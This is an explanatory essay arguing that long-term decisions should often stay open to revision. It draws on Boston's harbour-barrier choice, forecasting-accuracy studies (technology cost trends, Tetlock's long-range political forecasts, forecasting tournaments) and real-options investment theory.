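# Long-term thinking and long-term planning: the case for keeping decisions open to revision

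## What separates long-term thinking from long-term planning

Long-term thinking means considering what a choice will lead to over decades or longer. Long-term planning means deciding now what to do at various points along the way. People often use the two phrases interchangeably, and the activities do tend to go together, since an organisation that worries about 2070 will usually write a plan with dates in it. But someone can care about 2070 and study it closely while deciding very little about it today. Engineers, economists, civil servants and company founders disagree about when that is better.

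Boston faced a choice of this kind in 2018. Parts of the city are low-lying and the sea is rising, and a 2016 city report, *Climate Ready Boston*, had recommended studying whether a barrier across the harbour could hold back coastal floods. Paul Kirshen, who led the study at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told reporters that either of the two barriers his team considered would take about three decades to build and cost $6.5 billion to $12 billion, compared with $1 billion to $2 billion for shore defences, according to CommonWealth Beacon. Kirshen, Borrelli and colleagues advised the city to rely on shore defences for the next several decades, because these would work sooner, cost less and leave more room to respond to new technology and new information about sea level. Even if the city chose a barrier, it would need shore defences to prevent flooding while it designed and built one.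 Kirshen expected the shore defences to last "through to 2070 or 2080", as he put it in KSL's *Boston harbor barrier could take 30 years, cost $12B*, and thought Boston could reconsider a barrier in a few decades.

### Looking far, deciding now, and being able to undo it

That advice contains answers to three separate questions: how far ahead the city should look, how much it should decide now, and how hard its decisions would be to undo.

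A decision-maker's horizon is how far ahead they consider consequences, whether or not they decide anything that far ahead. Kirshen's team looked towards the end of the century. Someone who wanted to start on the barrier at once would have had the same horizon, so the difference between them cannot be their horizon.

Long-term thinking and long-term planning differ in how much people settle today. In a fixed plan, people settle a sequence of future decisions now and carry them out whatever they learn later. Boston would have had such a plan if it had committed in 2018 to finish the design by 2030, start building in 2040 and close the gates in 2070. In a revisable plan, people settle the next steps, and when and how they will reconsider the later ones. Kirshen's advice comes close to this, although "in a few decades" is vague. In *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the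 Environment Agency has named 2040 as the year for choosing the Thames defences that must be working by 2070.

Long-term planning also differs from making decisions that are hard to undo. A fixed plan on paper binds nobody tightly, because the next mayor can drop it. If the city signs a building contract with heavy penalties for withdrawal, it has made a commitment, which is an arrangement that makes a later change of course impossible or costly. Once the concrete is in the harbour, the city has also made an irreversible decision, one that nobody can undo or that costs far more to undo than to make. People can make both without a long-term plan. For example, a developer may fill in a marsh to build a car park without having thought past next year.

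Doing nothing can also be irreversible, because every measure has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it in operation. If Boston's shore defences hold until 2070 and a barrier takes 30 years to build, the city must decide by 2040, or earlier if design and permits take additional years. If it lets that date pass without discussing the matter, it has in effect ruled out having a barrier in 2070, even if its officials believe they are keeping their options open.

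All of this would matter less if the city knew how much the sea would rise. Some uncertainty is manageable, as when an insurer does not know which houses will burn but can estimate well how many will. Deep uncertainty is harder to manage. It means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disagreement over how to value the outcomes. In the case of a harbour, scientists may disagree about how ice sheets break up, and so about the odds of a metre of extra water by a given date, while residents may disagree about what they would give up to keep an open harbour. To make a fixed plan, someone has to choose one answer to each of these questions and build on it.

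### How much planning is worth doing

Perry Chen, the principal founder of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, told Vikas Shah in Thought Economics' *Perry Chen on Kickstarter's Impact & Public Benefit Mission* that complexity and uncertainty require "long-term thinking, not long-term planning". He wants leaders to have a sense of direction, be able to say that they do not know, and still make sound decisions with the information they have, rather than fool themselves with "meaningless 5-year plans". He argues that people tell simple stories about complicated things because a predictable world feels safer and because the stories let leaders believe they have the answers.

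Chen does not compare firms that planned with firms that did not, so he is stating a position more than giving evidence for it. His own company's actions are more informative. In 2015 Kickstarter became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to a social purpose, which Chen describes as encoding its mission into its fiduciary responsibility. Chen, a founder who dismisses five-year plans, deliberately committed the company to a purpose that would be hard to change, but left open how to pursue it.

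In *Betting the Spread on Inexorables* (2017), the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao argues against nearly all planning. His premise, which is hard to dispute, is that "you cannot plan better than you can predict". By a plan he means a mostly predetermined series of actions on a schedule. He thinks people who credit their success to a five-year plan actually bet on a powerful trend, such as the falling price of computing, and then tried many short-lived projects that depended on it. He therefore advises picking a trend, spreading small experiments around it, and looking at most one or two steps ahead. He would have a novelist write three or four rival first chapters instead of outlining twenty chapters, and would have chief executives who complain of quarterly pressure seek out weekly pressure. Rao admits that he noticed both cryptocurrency and the nationalist politics of the 2010s early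 but got the timing and size of each wildly wrong. This tends to support his premise, because he knew enough to bet on each trend but not nearly enough to schedule his actions around it.

This method still involves a good deal of long-term thinking, since choosing the trend is a judgement about years ahead, but it may not apply widely. Rao's models are natural selection and the free market, which have produced a great deal with almost no foresight. Both work by discarding failures from among many species or firms, whereas Boston has only one harbour. Rao makes an exception where people have to contain a loss, as with health insurance, safety, paying the rent and not defaulting on loans. Flood defence plainly belongs on that list, and so does much of what governments do. Outside writing and start-ups, the exception may well cover more cases than the rule.

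The shared trend is also a weakness, because ten experiments that rest on one assumption will fail together if the assumption is wrong. Rao recognizes this danger in finance, citing the hedge fund LTCM, but he argues that in innovation the same correlation lets a success in one experiment spill over into the others. Successes can spill over this way only while the trend lasts.

The economist Robin Hanson shares much of Rao's complaint but still finds planning useful. In *How Planning Helps*, he collects cases of people relying on plans too much: corporate strategies that are too detailed and too infrequent, engineers who design at length when they could build prototypes, very large projects that keep failing, and courts that excuse a firm because it had a plan to prevent a harm, even if the plan did not work. He suspects that people plan partly to impress one another. But people learn nothing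 from trial and error, the usual alternative, if they vary the wrong things or watch the wrong results. Making a plan helps them see which quantities seem to matter. If those are the ones worth tracking, planning was worthwhile even if the plan was wrong about what would happen or which direction to push in. For Boston, these quantities would presumably include the rate of sea-level rise, how often water gets past the new shore defences, and the price of a barrier.

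This is probably the most useful idea in the exchange, because it gives planning a purpose that does not depend on accurate prediction. Hanson applies it to the long-term future of humanity and, at the end, to risks from AI. When he wrote the essay, he thought that a few people should work out what to track and that the rest should mostly wait for concrete things to go wrong and then fix them. That works if the early failures are small enough to learn from, but if the first serious one might leave no chance to recover, somebody has to act beforehand. Hanson does not discuss this limit in the essay.

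According to one adviser to British officials, governments that take the long term seriously already work somewhere between a timetable and a series of experiments. *A practical guide to long-term planning*, which the adviser posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as weeatquince in October 2021, describes the pattern. Officials begin with a lasting vision, often undated. They then set a few broad targets 10 to 30 years out, more detailed targets a few years ahead, and a programme of work for the near term, ideally with someone to check on progress. In British climate policy, the broad target is net zero emissions by 2050. The Climate Change Committee recommends limits on emissions 5 to 15 years ahead, and ministers work out the policies to meet them. Forestry England has an undated aim of resilient and valued forests, and its plans for individual forests mostly run for ten years, though some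 look briefly 30 or 50 years ahead. The government's 2021 review of defence and foreign policy paired a picture of Britain in 2030 with priorities for 2025.

Targets beyond about 30 years are rare. The author takes this observation from a book, *The Good Ancestor*, and finds the practice sensible because the future is so uncertain that most institutions can do no better than aim to be well placed in about 30 years for whatever comes next. Short institutional horizons, which the same post describes, could also explain why longer targets are rare. British ministers expect to be in power for 18 months to two years, the Treasury estimates a policy's effects for five years and ignores the rest, and the official calculator for the impact of regulations covers only ten years. Such institutions would avoid 50-year targets even if those targets were a good idea. The author replies that policymakers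 in forestry and climate have good incentives to look far ahead, yet still limit their plans to a few decades. This supports the author's view, but the evidence comes from only two fields, with examples mostly from one country, and it shows what careful officials do, which isn't necessarily what works. The author found a decent theoretical case for these methods and some empirical evidence, but had not had time to examine either in depth.

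The same post includes an exception to the 30-year limit for plans that have monitoring and prearranged changes of course from the start. Such plans are uncommon but may reach further. People can also use a very long horizon without planning over it. One reader replied that concern for the distant future can help people choose what to work on, and that the work itself may then have a close goal. For example, a person might choose nuclear disarmament for the sake of later centuries and spend the next few years trying to restore a single lapsed treaty.

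Students of government had a version of this argument much earlier. In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper defended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small reforms that a society can check and correct, against attempts to rebuild society from a blueprint. Charles Lindblom's essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) described officials who compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and repeat the process indefinitely. Lindblom thought this better than trying to survey every option, which no official knows enough to do. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that this approach amounted to inertia and, as Pal (2011) recounts in *Assessing incrementalism*, that innovative policy could not rely on it. Blokland, in *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, answers that a preference for small steps does not determine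 how fast they follow one another or where they lead. Lindblom's belief that small steps are easy to reverse has held up less well because, as Pal argues, even small decisions gather supporters who will fight to keep them. Some decisions also cannot be made in small steps. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, citing Ian Lustick, gives the example of large weapons purchases. A harbour barrier is another, since it keeps out no water until it is complete. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, finds that Lindblom's full strategy has almost disappeared while its separate elements thrive in many applied fields. A revisable plan differs from muddling through because its makers may look as far ahead as any blueprint-maker, whereas Lindblom's officials give limited thought to consequences.

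### The claim, and what would count against it

A fair test compares two people who care equally about the distant future, look equally far ahead and know the same things today. One settles the whole sequence of decisions now, as well as present knowledge allows. The other settles only the steps that cannot wait, and decides when and how to reconsider the rest. The strongest form of the claim is that the second person will often get better results under uncertainty, especially deep uncertainty. Defending revision against a planner who stubbornly ignores evidence would be much easier, but would prove very little.

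Anyone who keeps a plan open to revision can also leave it alone. The reviser can do what a fixed planner would have done unless something new turns up, and can then use the new information. Economists call the gain from being able to decide later, with more information, option value. So if revising took no time, effort or money, if later decision-makers used their freedom well, and if nobody else's behaviour depended on the plan, the reviser could never expect to do worse than the fixed planner. Each of those conditions can fail, and most of the serious disagreement is about how often they fail.

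Accurate long-range forecasts would weaken the claim without refuting it, because there would be little left to learn and reviews would waste money. Late warnings would weaken it more. If a barrier takes 30 years to build but Boston gets only 15 years' warning that it needs one, the city will have gained nothing by waiting and would have done better to start early on a guess.

Officials who face an election can use their power to revise a plan to put off every expensive step, and call it flexibility. A fixed plan with mistakes in it could easily do better than a revisable one that nobody carries out. The case for revisable plans would be much weaker if, in practice, reviews rarely took place, changed nothing, or only ever weakened earlier decisions.

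The claim that long-term decisions should often stay open to revision is hardest to defend when other people act on the plan. A company might build a factory, or a country might give up a weapon, only if it believes that the other side will not change course later. The freedom to revise then does harm even if nobody uses it, because the factory does not get built. Better forecasts and reviews would not help. If such cases are common among decisions about the distant future, or if people cannot tell beforehand which decisions are of this kind, "often" is too strong.

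## How forecasts go out of date, and what updating recovers

Keeping later decisions open helps only if people will know more when they make them. How much more they will know depends on the subject. The gain can be large for anything that grows or shrinks by a percentage each year, because a small mistake about the rate becomes a large mistake about the result.

At 3% growth a year, an economy is 2.4 times its starting size after 30 years, and at 5% it is 4.3 times. If two forecasters disagree about which rate is right, their forecasts will differ by 2% after the first year, which hardly anyone would notice, and by almost 80% after 30. The gap opens sooner when growth is faster. A quantity that doubles every 12 months is 32 times as large after five years, while one that doubles every 8 months is 181 times as large. If a forecast assumed 12 months and the truth was 8, the real figure would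 be 41% above the forecast after one year and nearly six times the forecast after five. A check after the first year would show that something was wrong, with four years left to act on it.

### The arithmetic of a growing error

Few things grow this smoothly, and forecasters have to estimate the rate from records full of chance variation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, worked out how much error to expect in forecasts of a technology's cost. Their basic model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. (Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps.) The cost doesn't tend to return to its old path after a shock, so the next change starts from wherever the last one ended.

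The forecaster in this model averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the trend, then extends it τ years ahead. Shocks still to come will push the cost off that line. If each has variance σ², then τ of them contribute σ²τ. The estimated trend will also be somewhat wrong, because past shocks affect the average. The average has a variance of σ²/m, and repeating the same mistake every year for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The variance of the total error is therefore about

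σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation σ of 0.1, or roughly 10%, and the forecaster has ten years of data. The outcome ten years ahead has a 95% chance of falling within a factor of 2.4 of the forecast. Thirty years ahead, the factor is 8.6. The forecaster normally has to estimate σ from the same ten years of data, which raises the factors to about 2.7 and 12.

At ten years, the coming shocks and the mistaken trend matter equally. At thirty, the mistaken trend accounts for three quarters of the variance, and more data can reduce that part. A forecaster who starts again every ten years, using everything recorded by then, never faces the thirty-year error:

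| Target year | Factor if forecast in year 0 | Factor if forecast ten years beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 8.6 | 2.0 |

By year 20, the forecaster can see where two decades of shocks have led. The record is also three times as long, which improves the estimate of the trend.

Updating a forecast helps only with decisions that can wait. Anyone ordering a harbour barrier with a 30-year lead time still has to rely on a 30-year forecast.

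### Trying the method on old technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting, which means picking a date in the past, ignoring everything after it, and forecasting what came next. They started with records for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar modules, polyethylene and Japanese beer. For every possible starting date, they estimated the trend from only the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

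The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way and so cancel out less than independent shocks would. When Farmer and Lafond added a single number for this tendency, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. With that number, the ranges in the example above widen from 2.4 to 3.2 at ten years and from 8.6 to about 18 at thirty. The match is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would have been, because they chose the number to fit the errors and a direct estimate from the cost records was much lower, but it does count for something that one number had to fit twenty horizons.

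The selection of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which costs had fallen, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have done. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 technologies they left out. Even for the technologies that did improve, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred.

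Errors shrank as the researchers increased the data behind each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as expected if trends are stable. This is good evidence that a forecaster who comes back later with more data will do better. If a trend breaks, old data will skew new forecasts for a while, but a plan that nobody revisits will keep relying on the old trend indefinitely.

The shocks are also much larger for some technologies than for others, and tend to be largest for those that improve fastest. A σ of 0.1 is about right for a technology that gets 10% cheaper each year. Memory chips improved much faster and had a σ of 0.38. With ten years of data, a five-year forecast of their cost would be uncertain by a factor of 7.7, nearly as much as the thirty-year forecast in the example. So a five-year plan in one industry can be about as speculative as a thirty-year plan in another.

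Changing the forecasting method may be a poor substitute for waiting for better data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on how much of a product firms have made, since costs tend to fall as production accumulates. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and in the vast majority of cases both methods missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

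The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, when it stood at $0.82 per watt. Extending that trend gives about 15 cents in 2030. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%, so they could be fairly confident that prices would fall. But their figures imply a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.13. A government could reasonably have prepared for cheap solar power on this basis, but it would have been unwise to set the 2030 subsidy in advance.

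Making a new forecast does not help if forecasters repeat the old mistake. Farmer and Lafond cite expert forecasts that, for several decades, put the cost of nuclear power in the United States too low by about a factor of three. Those experts had many chances to see how earlier forecasts had turned out.

### What experts saw 25 years ahead

Politics offers fewer long series of numbers to extend, so forecasters have to rely more on judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events, mostly within one to five years, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the summary in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, or than a simple extrapolation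 of past rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Everyone became less accurate the further ahead they forecast. The 2005 study did not show that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, a common exaggeration in popular accounts, and it had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

The 2024 paper does include some longer-range forecasts, which Tetlock collected from small groups in 1988 and 1997. The last outcomes weren't known until 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers wanted topics where change is slow but does happen. Over 25 years, the events in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions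 occurred.

Each answer received a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they were not simply predicting more events. The specialists' score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years. Someone who knew in advance that 12% of the events would occur and answered 12% every time would have scored about 0.10.

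Border changes were harder to forecast. Specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened. At 25 years both groups scored about 0.15, only slightly better than the 0.17 they could have scored by knowing just the true overall rate.

Part of the decline over time is built into the score, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and a forecaster who says "no" to nearly everything looks better when little happens. The study also has serious weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues point out themselves. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were specialists. People spent about a minute on each country and could not give a probability between 0% and 10%, so 65% of all their answers were zero. The researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and the period was fairly calm. The results show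 that 25-year political forecasts are not always worthless, but they do not show that they are usually good.

The forecasters also had trouble compounding risks over time. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year, and each year is independent, the chance over a century is 63%. A 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25 if the risk stays constant. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, though the proliferation specialists came closest. A planner who makes this mistake will underestimate the long-term risk even if their short-term estimate is correct.

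### Three years of surprises

A more recent test shows how quickly forecasts can go wrong when the subject changes fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute held between June and October 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

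Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did. On three other AI tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given between a 7% and 20% chance to the scores that models achieved. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from specialists.

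The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected progress to be faster than it was. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. A general rule such as "technology moves faster than experts think" could not have corrected the errors in both fields, because AI moved faster than forecast and climate technology moved more slowly. The remedy was to revisit the forecasts in 2023 and 2024, when people could see that AI scores were rising and hydrogen was staying expensive.

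Over the whole set of questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The institute explains that these rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat assuming that the trend continues.

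For a planner, this is mildly encouraging. Extending a trend is cheap, and anyone can do it again each year.

### Who gains from changing their mind

Most of these studies scored forecasts that people made once. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, let people change their forecasts whenever they liked until the answer was known. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used the project's records to study how good forecasters revise. It covered 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions were about world politics, and half of them closed within 81 days.

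The most accurate people revised often and in small steps. Atanasov and colleagues sorted forecasters by their habits on one half of the questions and scored them on the other half, so that good luck on a particular question could not produce the pattern. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so their numbers are larger than Tetlock's. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions scored 0.29, and those who made infrequent, large ones scored 0.43. The average participant made only two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, so "often" here means something like three forecasts in three months.

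How often people revised their forecasts and how much they changed them each time reflected different strengths. People who revised often started out no more accurate than others, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. People who revised in small steps were more accurate at the start and had less to correct. They also scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning, while the frequent revisers knew more about politics, were more open-minded and clicked on more news links.

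Telling people to make smaller changes would therefore be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made the scores 0.3% better. On the whole, people had revised their forecasts by about the right amount, or slightly too little.

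But people can also revise too much, by reacting to news that means little. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a way to detect this without knowing the right forecast at any point. Someone who handles evidence correctly should, on average, become more certain as their beliefs move. The paper measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If that person eventually learns the answer, their total movement should on average equal their initial uncertainty.

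Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

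Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, where the uncertainty is 0.25, and keeps swinging to 80% and back. Each swing, in either direction, adds 0.09 to the total movement, so after four swings the movement is 0.36 and the forecast is back at 50%. One such episode proves little, since the news may have been contradictory. Under Augenblick and Rabin's stricter bound, it would take about 30 swings to reject correct updating in a single case, so the test becomes useful when it pools many forecasts.

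They applied it to nearly 600,000 estimates by 3,408 people, also from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. People who revised their estimates too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, which suggests a habit more than a run of unusual news. Prices on a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% once the researchers removed very small trades.

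This seems to conflict with the finding that slightly larger revisions would have helped. Both can be true, because a person may swing back and forth too much and still stop short of the right answer. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the same movement test to their own forecasters, frequent revisers showed some excess movement, but infrequent revisers showed more. Excess movement was greatest among people who made large changes, while those who made small ones were close to the ideal. So looking at a forecast often doesn't seem to be what makes people overreact.

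### Does revising cause the accuracy?

People who revise their forecasts often may be diligent people who would have forecast well anyway. If so, making others revise more often would achieve little. None of these studies tested this directly by randomly assigning some forecasters to revise weekly and others monthly.

Forecasters who revised often did not make better first forecasts than others. Their advantage appeared after they had revised, so frequent revision is probably not just a sign of talent. This is consistent with newer forecasts being better because they use newer information.

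Some of the gain from updating may be almost mechanical. On 73% of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify, the forecaster had to say whether something would happen by a deadline, and it didn't happen. A forecaster could improve on such a question without reading any news, by lowering the probability as the deadline approached. This is still a benefit of revising. It also means that a steady drift in one direction isn't evidence that a forecaster is stubborn.

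Returning to a question does not by itself improve a forecast. People who more often went back and entered the same number again were slightly less accurate. Organisations hold many annual reviews of this kind, in which a committee reads the plan and confirms it.

The project did randomise training, giving about half of the participants roughly an hour on how to use past rates, combine sources and update on new information. The training improved their accuracy by 8% to 10%. It also made their revisions 12% smaller and 15% more frequent, although the difference in frequency could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training and more frequent ones for 17%, though the margin of error on the second figure includes zero. These estimates assume that the training changed nothing else that affects both revisions and accuracy,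 such as how carefully people thought about their first forecast. That is a strong assumption, since the forecasters who revised in small steps owed most of their accuracy to their first forecasts.

Diligence probably improves forecasts partly because diligent people gather information and revise their forecasts to reflect it. The benefit of revising more often probably levels off. Among superforecasters working in teams, who averaged five forecasts per question, the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and statistically uncertain. We also can't infer from these results how often to review a plan, because changing a tournament forecast takes only a little time, whereas changing a plan may mean cancelling contracts.

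### What stays predictable for decades

Forecasts can last for decades when they concern things that change very slowly or depend heavily on what already exists. Population is the usual example. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that long-range forecasts are often harder to score than short ones, but one it lists is fairly easy to score. In 1980, forecasters expected the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecasters had much less to guess because everyone who would be over 20 in 2000 had already been born.

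The price of coal, after inflation, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, according to Farmer and Lafond. Someone in 1890 who predicted that coal would cost about the same in the 2010s would have been right, though the price in any year between could have been well above or below that.

In politics, the nuclear forecasts probably lasted better than the border forecasts because the causes of proliferation are better understood. Building a bomb takes particular materials, skills and years of work, and outsiders can often see whether a government is trying. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of the experts' judgements: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether reassurance or pressure could stop it. No comparable list exists for secessions. In 1997 one forecaster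 named South Asia and North Korea as the main worries and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

A fixed plan is safest when it rests on facts like these. But a record of successful forecasts in a quiet period is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare catastrophes. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-specialists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the same forecasts would have scored worse and hurt the specialists' reputation for foresight.

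Accuracy over a few years also doesn't show whom to believe about the end of the century. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Among Tetlock's nuclear forecasters, the specialists had the better record, but their average estimate of the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2097 was 40%, close to the non-specialists' 42%. Their record therefore gives no reason to prefer a higher or a lower figure.

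## The value of postponing a decision that cannot be undone

People who expect to know more in a few years must decide whether that knowledge is worth delaying a project's benefits. Business schools have long taught that a project should go ahead if its expected benefits are at least as large as its cost. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists showed that this rule can be badly wrong when the decision is irreversible and the opportunity will still exist next year.

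### A factory that can wait

Pindyck (1990) uses an imaginary factory to explain the problem in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. The factory costs $800, takes no time to build, and makes one widget a year forever with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so an income of $100 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $1,000 now.

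If the firm builds now, it sells one widget for $100 and can expect an average of $100 a year afterwards. That income is worth $1,100, which is $300 more than the factory costs. By the usual rule, the firm should build.

But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price rises. If the price rises, the income of $150 a year is worth $1,500 today and the $800 the firm would spend next year is worth $727, so it would gain $773. If the price falls, the firm doesn't build and keeps its $800.

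| | Price rises to $150 | Price falls to $50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $800 | −$200 | $300 |
| Wait, then decide | $773 | $0 | $386 |

The option value is the difference between the two averages, or $86. By waiting, the firm gives up $27 if the price rises and saves $200 if it falls. Pindyck's firm does better to wait even though it cares only about the average and doesn't dislike risk. Waiting would still be better if the firm could hedge its price risk on a futures market.

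Waiting is no longer worthwhile if the factory costs $600. The factory would then pay for itself even if the price fell, so waiting would prevent no loss, and it would leave the firm $45 worse off if the price rose. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than about $642.

He also varies the chance of a price rise. At the original cost of $800, the firm should build immediately only if that chance exceeds 88%. A pessimist who put it at 30% and an optimist who put it at 80% would therefore both wait, without having to settle their disagreement. This is useful under deep uncertainty, although the two would still have to agree roughly on what the firm stands to gain or lose.

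### What waiting has to offer

The $86 advantage of waiting disappears if any of several features of the example change. If the firm could sell the factory back next year for the full $800, building now would be worth $414 and the firm would have no reason to wait. It could collect a year's income, then sell the factory if the product's price fell.

For waiting to be worthwhile, the firm must also learn something that could change its decision. If it would know no more about the price next year than it does now, waiting would only delay the same gamble and reduce the investment's value from $300 to $273. If the price were going to move to either $125 or $75, the factory would be worth at least $825 next year, so the firm would build in either case. The firm would still lose $27 by waiting, even though it would learn the exact price.

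Finally, waiting has value only if the opportunity lasts. In Pindyck's examples, it doesn't last because a patent or mineral lease is about to expire, or because a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. If the firm must build now or never, it should build, because the alternative to $300 is nothing.

### How much better than its cost a project should be

In most industries, news about a project's value arrives gradually. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published in a journal in 1986), McDonald and Siegel worked out what a firm should do when that value keeps changing. They assumed that the value, V, follows the same kind of random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for the cost of technologies. The firm can carry out the project at any time, with no deadline, by paying a cost I that it cannot recover.

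The firm has to choose a trigger, C, and invest when the project's value reaches it. A higher trigger means a larger profit, C − I, but the firm will have to wait longer for it and may never get it. On average, a dollar that the firm will receive when the value reaches C is worth (V/C)ᵝ today, so the opportunity is worth

(C − I) × (V/C)ᵝ

The exponent β, which is greater than 1, measures how heavily the firm pays for aiming higher. Raising the trigger by 1% lowers the present value of each dollar by about β%, while increasing the profit by C/(C − I) per cent. At the best trigger these are equal, which gives

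C = β/(β − 1) × I

Pindyck gives β as

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate, δ, is the return that investors require from a project this risky minus the rate at which they expect its value to grow. For many projects, δ is the yearly income that the firm gives up by waiting, as a share of the project's value.

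In Pindyck's main example, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, so σ² is 0.04. The term containing r − δ drops out, and β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The firm should therefore wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project is worth exactly its cost, investing today would bring no profit, but the right to invest later is worth 25 cents for each dollar of cost.

"Twice the cost" is only one result. With the interest rate still at 4%, the formula gives these multiples of cost:

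| Volatility | Payout rate 2% | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Pindyck considers a volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. Doubts about future taxes and subsidies raise the threshold too, which is one reason investors care about stable policy.

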